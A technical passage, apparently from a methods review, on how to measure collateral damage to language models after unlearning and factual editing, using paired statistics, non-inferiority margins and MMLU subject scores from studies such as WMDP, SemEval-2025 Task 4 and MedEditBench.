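Ordinary edits with MEMIT appear to have damaged the model's abilities, although Yang and colleagues conclude that both methods preserved them. In their results, the model's score fell by 8.6 points after these edits. That fall is too large to be chance even with 400 questions, and it removed 72% of the model's lead over guessing. The same model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%.

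A large sample doesn't justify a claim of no damage either. In the 2025 thesis *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, Banerjee used ROME to write harmful answers into Llama-2-7B. MMLU accuracy was 45.15% before editing and 44.73% and 44.88% in two edited versions. Banerjee infers that editing does not hinder the model's general abilities.

On all 14,042 questions, the larger fall of 0.42 points is a net loss of about 59 correct answers. That loss is statistically significant if fewer than 6.5% of the answers changed. If 10% changed, the 95% range runs from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 0.9, and if 20% changed, the loss could be as large as about 1.2 points. The scores therefore support the claim that any average loss was probably no larger than about one point, but they don't show that there was no loss. The thesis also reports two TruthfulQA scores,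 which measure resistance to common misconceptions, and one score for HellaSwag, a commonsense test. Counting MMLU, seven of the eight comparisons show a fall, and the largest is 2.5 points on TruthfulQA. Some of these falls may be due to chance, but together they are a reason for caution.

### Testing against a margin

To support a claim that a change was harmless, the tester can use a non-inferiority test, a method familiar from drug trials. An ordinary significance test assumes no loss and looks for evidence of one. A non-inferiority test assumes an unacceptable loss and looks for evidence against it. Before running the modified model, the tester fixes a margin $M$, the largest loss that would be acceptable. The model passes if the whole 95% range for the true loss lies below it:

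$$\text{measured loss} + 1.96\,SE_{\text{paired}} < M.$$

If the whole range lies above $M$, the model fails. If the range includes $M$, the result is undecided and the tester needs more questions. With this rule, a model whose true loss equals $M$ has about a 2.5% chance of passing. A large gain doesn't count against the model, though it may mean the test settings differed.

Take a hypothetical biosecurity unlearning run with a margin of 5 points for the near subjects. In virology, the model gets 83 of the 166 questions right before the change and 80 after it, with ten lost and seven gained. The measured loss is 1.8 points, and the standard error is

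$$\frac{1}{166}\sqrt{17 - \frac{3^2}{166}} = 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% range is therefore −3.1 to 6.7. The loss is nowhere near significant, but the range includes 5, so virology is undecided.

Across the four near subjects, the model loses 40 questions and gains 32 out of 720. The net loss is 1.1 points, with a standard error of 1.2 and a range of −1.2 to 3.4, so the group passes. This doesn't show that virology passes on its own. A 5-point margin on 720 questions allows a net loss of up to 36 questions, and if they were all in virology, that subject's score would have fallen by 22 points.

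A model can also pass with a statistically significant loss. The 4-bit version of Llama2-70b chat discussed earlier almost certainly lost some accuracy, but its estimated loss of 0.4 to 1.2 points would be well within a 2-point margin.

The minimum detectable loss also determines which margins are practical. The margin has to be at least 2.8 standard errors for a model with no true loss to pass 80% of the time. If 10% of the answers change, such a model would pass a 5-point margin about half the time in virology and only a third of the time in a 100-question subject. It would take about 314 questions to raise that to 80%. When a subject has too few questions, it is better to find more on the same topic than to widen the margin until the model passes.

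The margin should depend on how the model will be used. A hospital might accept a 3-point loss in law but not in clinical knowledge. The margin should also reflect the null run. If a harmless update of the same size lowers the score by 0.8 points, almost any update made with that method would fail a margin of 0.5. The margin should account for guessing too, because a 5-point fall from 60% removes a seventh of the model's lead over the 25% expected from guessing, while the same fall from 35% removes half of it.

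A tester who requires every near subject to pass doesn't need a correction for multiple tests, because each extra subject makes it harder for a damaged model to pass. However, adding subjects also makes an undamaged model more likely to get an inconclusive result in at least one of them.

### Pass marks in use

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning contest that used a much simpler rule. Teams had to make models forget invented stories, invented personal details and real biographies. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the organisers considered only entries with an MMLU accuracy above 37.1%, which was 75% of the score before unlearning. They wanted to exclude trivial solutions that wreck the model and still score well on forgetting or privacy.

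The contest needed such a rule because a high privacy score could make up for low MMLU accuracy. The final score was the mean of three parts: a score for forgetting and retaining the right texts, a privacy score, and MMLU accuracy. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Agrawal and Huang, 2025) reports that plain gradient ascent scored zero on the first part, 0.912 on privacy, and 26.9% on MMLU. Its mean of 0.394 would have beaten the fourth-placed team's 0.376.

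The rule also determined the winner. Agrawal and Huang's entry had a final score of 0.711, higher than the winner's 0.706, but the organisers excluded it because its MMLU accuracy was only 27.5%. Agrawal and Huang reported a baseline accuracy of 50.9%, while the organisers' floor implies about 49.5%. With either baseline, the model had lost around nine tenths of its advantage over random guessing.

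A floor of 75% of the baseline score is enough to exclude a severely damaged model, but it would be a poor test for collateral damage. From a baseline of 49.5%, it allows a fall of 12.4 points, about half the model's lead over random guessing. The top three teams' models lost only 2.4 to 5.9 points.

A stricter rule might require 99% of the baseline score. The table shows the losses each rule would allow on the full test, assuming the baseline model scores 49.5% in every subject.

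| Share of baseline score required | Largest fall allowed | Net loss of questions | Damage that would still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12.4 points | 1,737 | All of STEM and the social sciences reduced to guessing |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 69 | Virology and computer security both reduced to guessing |

Even the 99% rule misses the complete loss of two subjects, because together they have only 266 questions. Applying the rule to each subject separately would fail too many undamaged models. In a 100-question subject with a baseline of 75%, a net loss of one correct answer would fail the model. If ten answers switched between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely, an undamaged model would fail 38% of the time.

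Rules based on a share of the baseline score also become too lenient when that score is low. If the baseline is $A$ and the rule requires a share $\rho$ of it, a model that only just passes keeps

$$\frac{\rho A - 0.25}{A - 0.25}$$

of its lead over guessing. With $\rho = 0.75$, this is 61% for a baseline of 70% and zero for a baseline of 33.3%. Below that, a model could pass by guessing. The contest's organisers avoided the problem by setting no floor for the smaller model, which had 1 billion parameters and started close to chance.

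Agrawal and Huang report that their smaller model kept 88% of its baseline accuracy, falling from about 27% to 24%, but a model that had forgotten everything and guessed would have kept 93%. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' results, Llama2-7b scored 27.70% on their four subjects after 107 ordinary edits made by fine-tuning. That is just above 27.68%, which is 75% of its baseline, yet the same model scored almost zero on all three tests that required it to write text.

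A better rule would set the margin as a share of the model's accuracy above chance and apply it separately to the near and far groups. A group would pass if the upper end of the range for its loss, rather than the measured loss, fell within the margin.

### What to report

A single table can hold everything a reader needs to check the result. This example continues the hypothetical biosecurity run, with margins of 2 points for the full test and the far subjects and 5 points for everything else.

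| Questions from | Number | Before | After | Lost | Gained | Loss in points (95% range) | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 14,042 | 60.7% | 59.9% | 635 | 512 | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.3) | 2 | Pass |
| Far subjects | 11,572 | 60.0% | 59.1% | 500 | 400 | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.4) | 2 | Pass |
| Doubtful subjects | 1,750 | 62.0% | 61.1% | 95 | 80 | 0.9 (−0.6 to 2.3) | 5 | Pass |
| Near subjects | 720 | 69.4% | 68.3% | 40 | 32 | 1.1 (−1.2 to 3.4) | 5 | Pass |
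| Virology | 166 | 50.0% | 48.2% | 10 | 7 | 1.8 (−3.1 to 6.7) | 5 | Undecided |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 72.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 2 | 14.0 (6.2 to 21.8) | 5 | Fail |

The far subjects pass despite a significant loss, so the tester should describe the general damage as small, not absent. The near group passes even though medical genetics fails, because the model gained more correct answers than it lost in the two biology subjects. The exact method gives a range of 5.5 to 17.5 points for medical genetics, so that subject still fails. A paper that reported only the first row would have shown the model passing with a loss of less than one point.

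## What subject scores show after unlearning

Li and colleagues' 2024 study, which introduced the unlearning method CUT, is still a useful example because it reports scores for individual MMLU subjects as well as the average. Li and colleagues measure forgetting with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), their own multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They wanted the model to lose its knowledge of expert virology and how to reconstruct viruses, but keep its knowledge of general biology and general computer security.

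### CUT on Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B

On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, which is about what guessing would give. The table below shows how the MMLU scores changed. Its last column uses the unpaired standard error.

| Questions from | Number | Before | After | Net loss of correct answers | $z$ (unpaired) |
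|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 52.4% | 22.9% | 49 | 5.8 |
| Computer security | 100 | 63.0% | 50.0% | 13 | 1.9 |
| College computer science | 100 | 50.0% | 47.0% | 3 | 0.4 |
| College biology | 144 | 65.3% | 64.6% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Full test | 14,042 | 58.5% | 57.0% | about 211 | 2.5 |

The virology loss is clear. The model lost its entire lead over guessing in virology and 89% of its lead on the biosecurity questions, so it forgot ordinary virology at least as thoroughly as the knowledge CUT targeted. Many virology questions have wrong answer keys, so the loss of real knowledge was probably larger than 29.5 points.

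The drop in computer security has a z-score just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. A paired test would probably settle whether the drop is significant, since a net loss of 13 answers passes that threshold if no more than 43 of the 100 answers changed between right and wrong. Correcting for all 57 subjects would be too strict if Li and colleagues chose these four in advance.

College biology went from 94 correct answers to 93. That rules out a collapse but not a modest loss. If 10% of the answers changed, the 95% range for the true change runs from a gain of about 4.5 percentage points to a loss of about 5.9.

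The fall in the average is harder to explain. If the average weights all questions equally, virology and computer security account for only 62 of the 211 lost answers, or 0.44 of the 1.5 points, and the other two subjects in the table add just 0.03. Most of the fall therefore comes from the 53 subjects not in the table. A small loss across many of them is more likely than a large loss in the obvious candidates, high school biology and medical genetics. Those two have only 410 questions between them and would have had to fall by about 35 points to account for the rest. A loss of roughly one point per subject would be easy to miss in any single subject.

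On the project's web page, Li and colleagues describe MMLU accuracy as "nearly untouched", which is fair for the average. In the paper, they are more careful and write that CUT removes too much, including knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

CUT did more collateral damage to Yi-34B, a larger model. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9% in biosecurity and from 45.8% to 29.2% in cybersecurity, while MMLU accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.0%, or about 548 fewer correct answers. In a revised version of the study, the unmodified Yi-34B answers 95 virology questions and 84 computer security questions correctly. Even if CUT had made the model miss all 179, that would explain only 1.3 of the 3.9 points lost on MMLU.

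### RMU on three models

Li and colleagues later found that CUT worked because it made the activations on hazardous texts larger, and that the direction from expert to novice contributed nothing. They therefore switched to RMU, and the conference version of their paper presents only that method.

The baselines changed along with the method. The unmodified Zephyr-7B scores 58.5% on MMLU in the first version of the study, 58.1% in the revised results and 58.6% in a separate experiment on physics, law and economics. Its college biology score rose from 65.3% to 68.1%, a difference of four questions. The WMDP questions had changed in the meantime, but MMLU had not, so the most likely cause is a different version of the evaluation software or prompt. Comparisons of CUT with RMU should therefore use each method's own baseline.

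| Questions from | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP, chemistry (not a target) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
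| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Full MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

With RMU, the drop in computer security is no longer borderline, with an unpaired $z$ of 2.9 for Zephyr-7B, 6.1 for Yi-34B and 3.5 for Mixtral. College biology scores also fell in these models, by seven, seven and two questions respectively. None of the biology drops is convincing alone, and the three results are not independent because the models answered the same questions, but a small real loss is plausible.

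The four subjects account for about 0.5 of the 1.0 points that Zephyr-7B lost on the full test, 0.8 of the 2.0 that Yi-34B lost, and 0.3 of the 1.1 that Mixtral lost. So RMU also did some damage in other subjects, though on Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B it did less than CUT.

The chemistry row is a control. Its questions are also hard and about weapons, but RMU did not target them, and accuracy barely changed except in Yi-34B, where it fell 3.2 points. RMU evidently didn't make the models worse at dangerous-sounding questions in general.

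Li and colleagues also tracked Yi-34B's activations during training. Activations on hazardous texts grew sharply, while those on separate collections of biology and computing texts stayed close to normal, which they take as a sign that RMU preserves harmless knowledge. But they had built the biology collection by leaving out any paper that matched keywords from the biosecurity questions. It probably contained little virology, so this check was unlikely to detect the loss that MMLU revealed.

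Subject scores are most useful for comparing unlearning methods. Li and colleagues tested three older methods on Zephyr-7B: LLMU, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the texts it should forget; SCRUB, which trains it to disagree with the original model on those texts; and SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most for them. The table gives the drops in score, in points.

| Method | WMDP, biosecurity (target) | Virology | Computer security | College biology | Full MMLU |
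|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 4.2 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| SCRUB | 19.9 | 12.1 | 3.0 | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| SSD | 13.5 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 21.6 | 17.4 |
| RMU | 32.5 | 26.5 | 20.0 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

RMU has the largest virology loss, but that loss exceeds its average loss by 25.5 points and is almost entirely local, so virology scores alone exaggerate RMU's overall damage. LLMU and SSD hurt virology about as much as everything else, so their virology losses are mostly general damage. LLMU may therefore need a gentler update, and RMU a better boundary around its target.

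### Unlearning physics, law or economics

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues targeted whole MMLU subjects for unlearning. They took forget texts from openly licensed textbooks, from high school to graduate level, and chose topics that seemed fairly separate from the rest of the test. For each topic, they also named closely related subjects the model was supposed to keep: college and high school mathematics for physics, jurisprudence for law, and econometrics for economics.

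Unlearning law gave the worst results. With CUT on Zephyr-7B, jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 32.4% and the full MMLU score fell by 7.8 points. Part of the overall drop was intended, because the average includes the two subjects targeted for unlearning, professional law and international law. But these make up only 1,655 of the 14,042 questions, so they can account for at most about 4.0 of the 7.8 points. Jurisprudence, with 108 questions, accounts for another 0.3. At least about 3.5 points therefore came from subjects outside law.

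The same split works for the later results with RMU. For economics, the intended part is $628/14{,}042 \times 32.9 = 1.5$ points.

| Target | Target subjects | Near subjects to keep | Full MMLU | Intended part of the full fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (488 questions) | 38.8 → 27.0 | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 | 0.4 of 1.5 points |
| Law (1,655) | 56.7 → 27.8 | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 | 3.4 of 4.1 points |
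| Economics (628) | 60.2 → 27.3 | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 | 1.5 of 3.6 points |

These figures assume that the target scores weight every question equally. If Li and colleagues averaged the subject scores instead, the intended part for law is probably smaller. Models tend to score higher in international law than in professional law, so their scores can drop more in international law, which has only 121 questions.

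Of the three runs, the law run lowered the full average most, but most of that fall was intended. The economics run did more harm outside its target, where it lost roughly 300 correct answers, or about 2.1 points of the full average. Nearly all of those were in subjects that the results don't list. Econometrics, the near subject chosen for the check, lost only five correct answers out of 114, which could easily be chance. Management, marketing and business ethics would be worth checking, but only a full list of subject scores could show where the damage occurred.

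In the physics run, Zephyr-7B's mathematics score fell 5.4 points from 34.6%. Li and colleagues describe this change as small, but the model started only 9.6 points above guessing and lost more than half of that margin. The drop is itself uncertain, as the unpaired $z$ is about 1.6 on the 370 questions. Zephyr-7B was too weak in mathematics for this test to provide much evidence either way.

Whether the loss in jurisprudence counts as damage depends on what "law" was meant to cover. If the goal was to make the model forget all legal knowledge, the loss is a success. But Li and colleagues had listed jurisprudence among the subjects to keep, and they accept that the unlearning was imprecise.

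### How damage falls with distance

In these examples, scores usually fell most in the subjects closest to the target, but four or five subjects are too few to establish a pattern. Su and colleagues tested this far more widely in *PREUNLEARN*, using 100 forget sets from Wikipedia. Besides the multiple-choice questions described earlier, they measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was on average 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.42 times on unrelated topics.

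They also define a ratio that compares damage elsewhere with damage to the target:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity after} / \text{before, on other texts})}{\log(\text{perplexity after} / \text{before, on the forget set})}.$$

A value of 0 means no damage to the other texts, and 1 means as much damage as to the target. With the averages, the formula gives about 0.8 for texts on the same topic and 0.5 for texts on unrelated topics. The damage was smaller for less related texts, but gradient ascent without a retain loss was still barely selective.

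The ordering held for both models and all three methods, but the size of the damage varied widely. On the forget set, gradient ascent multiplied the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B by 12.85, while the other two methods multiplied it by between 1.05 and 1.65. Those methods were NPO (Negative Preference Optimization), which lowers the probability of unwanted answers relative to the original model, and UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted copy of its own predictions. With the same method and settings on Llama-3.1-8B, impact varied by a factor of 2.15 between forget sets, and sets whose passages closely resembled one another tended to do more harm. A single unlearning run is therefore weak evidence that a method is safe.

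Perplexity on unrelated topics more than doubled, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell by only 2.9 points. A model can become much worse at predicting a text and still pick the right answer from four options.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline with distance for facts about real people. Of the facts the model was meant to keep, those whose internal representations were closest to those of the forget set deteriorated most. The paper also compares KARU, a new reinforcement learning method, with older methods on Llama3-8B. The target and neighbour scores below measure, out of 100, how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. RULE is an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewards refusals, and the names in brackets are training algorithms.

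| Method | Target facts (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 63.5 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| RULE (PPO) | 30.3 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| KARU (GRPO) | 22.6 | 71.1 | 63.0 |

Across all the methods tested, the neighbour score dropped to between 61.4 and 81.4, while MMLU stayed between 62.7% and 63.6%. RULE with PPO lowered the neighbour score by 26 points without lowering the MMLU score. Splitting MMLU by subject would hardly have helped, because no subject covers facts closely related to particular celebrities. When the unlearning target is a set of people, questions about such facts have to come from outside MMLU.

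### Popular and rare facts

How well known a fact is may also affect the damage. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built a test called UNLamb from 11,600 questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. They ranked the facts by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects, then made one forget set from the most popular tenth and another from the least popular tenth, and kept the middle 80% as facts to retain. Before unlearning, they trained each model on all 11,600 questions so that it knew nearly all the answers. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, again as the share of the correct answer's wording that the model reproduced.

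| Forget set and method | Forgotten facts | Kept facts on the same subjects | All kept facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, before | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 67.0 |
| Popular, gradient ascent | 19.1 | 31.8 | 40.9 | 65.9 |
| Popular, NPO | 41.1 | 77.3 | 83.1 | 66.2 |
| Popular, RMU | 88.2 | 38.9 | 59.6 | 64.9 |
| Rare, before | 96.9 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 67.0 |
| Rare, gradient ascent | 63.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 | 67.0 |
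| Rare, NPO | 76.3 | 95.2 | 93.6 | 66.9 |
| Rare, RMU | 72.6 | 51.8 | 62.2 | 65.5 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove without collateral damage. With gradient ascent, removing popular facts cut the score on kept facts from 98.9 to 40.9, while removing rare facts cut it to 86.7. But the popular-fact run also removed far more of its target facts, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Dividing the drop in score on kept facts by the drop on the forget set gives about 0.72 for popular facts and 0.36 for rare ones, which still supports the conclusion. With NPO, the ratios are nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.26. The measure is crude because damage need not grow in proportion to forgetting, but it suggests that popularity matters less for some methods than the raw scores imply.

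Closeness to the target also mattered, though less consistently than in Su and colleagues' results. Kept facts that shared a subject with a forgotten fact usually did worse than other kept facts. Those that shared only an answer did not always do worse, and after gradient ascent on popular facts they scored 56.4, better than kept facts in general.

MMLU scores changed very little in comparison. Borisiuk and colleagues report a drop of at most 1.1 points, though their results show a drop of 2.1 for RMU on popular facts. Gradient ascent ruined more than half of the facts the model was meant to keep but lowered its MMLU score by only 1.1 points, a loss small enough to be accepted under many of the margins discussed earlier. Borisiuk and colleagues infer that the damage stays close to the target domain. Another possible reason is that freshly learned facts are easier to disrupt than knowledge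 from the original training, which MMLU mostly tests. The model had learned much of the UNLamb material just before unlearning began, since before the extra training it scored only 5 out of 100 on the rarest facts and 54 on the most popular.

### Pooled scores in later papers

Much of the later work reports MMLU as a single number. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still uses Zephyr-7B and treats MMLU as one retained set, and *EvoMU* (2026) reports only overall accuracy. *EvoMU* also uses the WMDP biosecurity questions themselves as the forget set, whereas Li and colleagues assumed that a method would never see them. A method that only has to make the model answer known questions incorrectly might preserve its virology score without removing the hazardous knowledge behind those questions, so a small MMLU loss is less informative in *EvoMU*.

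Subject scores from an earlier study can sometimes help show which subjects account for a drop in the overall MMLU score. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that Zephyr-7B scores 56.9% on MMLU after RMU and 55.0% after Adaptive RMU, a later variant. Its average accuracy on the hazardous questions is 28.4% after RMU and 26.0% after Adaptive RMU. The 1.9-point difference on MMLU is about 267 answers. In Li and colleagues' results, RMU had already reduced virology to chance and left computer security only 20 answers above it. If this RMU model was similar, it had little accuracy above chance left to lose in those two subjects, so the variant's extra losses must be mostly in others.

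In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tried to remove all biology knowledge from a model using Wikipedia articles, then left ten biology and health subjects out of the MMLU average. The score on the remaining subjects therefore reflects hardly any intended loss. Llama-3-8B's average on them fell from 64.1% to 60.7% with LLMU and to 54.6% with RMU.

That reverses the ranking in Li and colleagues' results, where RMU did far less general harm. The wider target may partly explain the reversal, as may the way Doshi and Stickland picked their models. They saved several versions during training and accepted one if it scored below 20% on the target, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 out of 10 in a conversation test. This rule allows a large loss, and they warn that results vary strongly from one saved version to the next, even with identical settings. The 6.1-point gap between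 the two methods could shrink or grow if someone repeated the training. Measuring how much would require testing several runs of each method, because adding MMLU questions doesn't capture variation between runs.

### Can the near loss be avoided?

Li and colleagues blame the virology loss partly on using Wikitext as retain data, and they urge others to try the subject-specific retain texts that they had set aside. However, the model can relearn the forgotten knowledge from texts so similar to the forget set.

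*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) also reports trouble with these collections, and with Wikitext, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. It attributes this to forget and retain texts that differ in too many irrelevant ways. A method can reach a low training loss by reacting to style or format, and then fail on the test questions. The remedy was to turn both collections into questions and answers by the same process, so that they differed mostly in subject matter. This is compatible with what Li and colleagues saw. Retain texts probably need to resemble the forget texts in form but stop short of the hazardous content, and that boundary is hard to draw in virology. The paper checks retained ability on a 40% sample of MMLU, which would include only about 66 virology questions, too few to show much about whether the new texts protect that subject.

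Xu and colleagues kept their retain facts and changed how often the model practised them. They give extra weight to those nearest the forget set. If a retain fact has rank $r$ by closeness, and $m$ is the number of facts that count as near, its weight is

$$w = 1 + \beta \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{r}{m}\right),$$

so the nearest fact gets almost $1+\beta$ times the normal weight and distant ones get no bonus. Adding this step raised the neighbour score from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with the other. The target score changed by half a point or less. That is a useful gain for little cost, although the model still remained some 16 to 20 points below the original on neighbouring facts.

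**More selective updates.** The second approach tries to prevent the damage, and *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* supports it with an example. Making a model forget that the capital of France is Paris also weakened "the capital of Italy is Rome", about 75% as strongly. The effect tended to be stronger for countries closer to France and very weak in languages with other alphabets. The update had apparently weakened the model's understanding of the English word "capital" as well as the fact about Paris. Similarly, a method meant to remove hazardous virology may also weaken the model's understanding of what a virus is.

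The proposed technique, Disruption Masking, updates a weight only if the gradient for forgetting and the gradient for keeping the retain texts point the same way. In a later comment, its developers report that an improved version cut accuracy on WMDP questions from 40% to 28% with very little harm to the model's predictions on general web text. One commenter objected that an earlier comparison let the retain loss rise so far that the model would have been of little use, and a developer agreed that slower forgetting would have preserved more. Testing on general web text can also miss damage to subjects close to the unlearned material. Even the overall MMLU score can hide such damage, since RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score by only one point while wiping out its performance on virology.

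Some loss in subjects close to the unlearned topic may be worth accepting. Knowing how viruses replicate is part of what someone needs to build a biological weapon, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* finds that harmful and harmless texts on related topics activate much the same regions inside a model. Li and colleagues accept that unlearning inherently reduces a model's capabilities. They suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

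The WMDP Benchmark expects unlearning to do less collateral damage in biology than in cybersecurity. It suggests that some purely offensive biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, can be removed without much harm to medicine, whereas most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. In the paper's own tests, however, RMU removed a larger share of above-chance accuracy in virology than in computer security on all three models. This may only be because MMLU's virology questions are closer to the knowledge targeted for removal than its computer security questions are. The researchers were unsure that the benefits of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the drawbacks, and they didn't attempt it.

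Approved access would help a virologist, but not a nursing student who has a question about measles and no reason to apply. The argument also justifies a loss only if it allows more forgetting. In Xu and colleagues' results, KARU with GRPO forgot more than RULE with PPO and scored almost ten points higher on neighbouring facts, so at least that much of RULE's loss was unnecessary. In UNLamb, RMU lowered the score on facts it was meant to keep by about 39 points, and the score on the popular facts it targeted by only 12. Anyone who defends a drop in virology as necessary for safety should therefore compare methods that reach the same score on the hazardous questions. If one method keeps more virology than another, the other's extra loss was avoidable.

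## What subject scores show after factual edits

Editing single facts can do the same kind of local damage as unlearning a topic. The most useful evidence comes from MedEditBench, a 2025 test of medical fact editing by Chen and colleagues. They edited medical facts one after another into three models and scored MMLU's health subjects separately from the rest.

### A hundred medical edits

The facts came from two collections of medical exam questions. For each model, Chen and colleagues picked questions it had answered wrongly and edited in the right answers, so every edit should have made the model slightly better at medicine. They expressed each fact as the bare answer, a passage from a textbook or similar source, or an explanation the model had generated from that passage.

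The medical group consists of eight MMLU subjects: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, human aging, medical genetics, nutrition, professional medicine and virology. These have 1,640 questions, and the other 49 subjects have 12,402. The table gives the losses in points after 100 edits with AlphaEdit.

| Model | Eight health subjects | Other 49 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | 9.5 | 3.3 |
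| LLaMA-3B | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 28.3 | about 1.8 (estimated below) |

Correcting a hundred medical errors made all three models worse at medicine. Chance can't explain the declines, because even if 20% of the health answers changed, the paired standard error would be only about 1.1 points.

The way these methods write facts probably explains this. An edit also shifts the output for other keys that overlap with the edited one, and these shifts add up over a series of edits. If all the edits concern medicine, a medical question probably overlaps with many of them, while a question about contract law overlaps with few. AlphaEdit protects a sample of general knowledge, but that sample may contain little about a topic like corneal dystrophy.

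The other 49 subjects include high school biology, college biology and human sexuality, so their loss isn't purely damage far from the edits. If those three subjects fell as much as the health subjects did on LLaMA-8B, they would account for 0.6 points of the 3.3-point loss.

### Why "other" fell the most

Chen and colleagues also give scores for MMLU's four official groups. The table shows the losses in points.

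| Model | Edits | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | 50 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA-8B | 100 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA-3B | 50 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA-3B | 100 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 50 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 100 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 16.5 |

After 100 edits, Qwen-7B's score had fallen by 16.5 points on "other" and by 1.1 to 3.1 points on the remaining groups. The drop on "other" was larger mainly because that group contains seven of the eight health subjects.

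The group scores make it possible to check how much of the fall those seven explain. For the unedited LLaMA-3B, weighting the four groups by number of subjects, with anatomy in STEM, gives an overall score of 60.7%, the same figure Chen and colleagues report. Weighting by number of questions would give 62.3%. Their averages therefore seem to count every subject equally, including the 13 in "other".

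If each health subject on Qwen-7B lost the average 28.3 points, the seven in "other" account for $7 \times 28.3 / 13 = 15.2$ of the 16.5 points that group lost, and anatomy accounts for 1.5 of the 3.1 points that STEM lost. Without the eight health subjects, the other 49 lost about 1.8 points on average. The same calculation for LLaMA-8B gives 3.3 points, which matches the reported figure.

The damage to Qwen-7B also spread to more subject groups as edits accumulated. After 50 edits, only the "other" group had lost more than 0.4 points. The next 50 edits lowered the STEM score by another 2.7 points and the social sciences score by 2.1.

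Halfway through the medical edits on LLaMA-8B, after 50 edits, the "other" group, which includes the medical subjects, had lost less than STEM or the social sciences. Some of that difference may be chance, because a group score has a standard error of about 0.6 points if 10% of the answers change. But a tester who looked only at the four official groups would have had no reason to suspect medicine in particular.

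### Local loss, erosion and collapse

MEMIT, which has no projection to protect other facts, did far more damage. The table shows LLaMA-3B's results in one of the six settings that Chen and colleagues tried. In that setting, the edits inserted explanations of 100 to 150 tokens.

| MEMIT edits | Full MMLU | Health subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| 20 | 54.9% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
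| 50 | 25.4% | 22.8% | 25.8% |

After 20 edits, the overall score had fallen by 5.8 points, the health score by 18.0, and the score on all other subjects by 3.4. After 50 edits, the model scored no better than chance on any subject.

These stages are easier to compare if we calculate how much of the model's lead over guessing was lost in each group, as a percentage. In a local loss, the model loses a large percentage on the near subjects and little on the far ones. In general erosion, it loses a small and similar percentage on all of them. In a collapse, it loses about 100% in every group. The next table applies this measure to four runs on LLaMA-3B.

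| Run | Share of lead lost, health | Share of lead lost, other subjects | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, 100 edits | 24% | 9% | Local loss with some erosion |
| MEMIT, 20 edits | 47% | 10% | Larger local loss with similar erosion |
| MEMIT, 50 edits | 106% | 98% | Collapse |
| ROME, 50 edits | 97% | 103% | Collapse |

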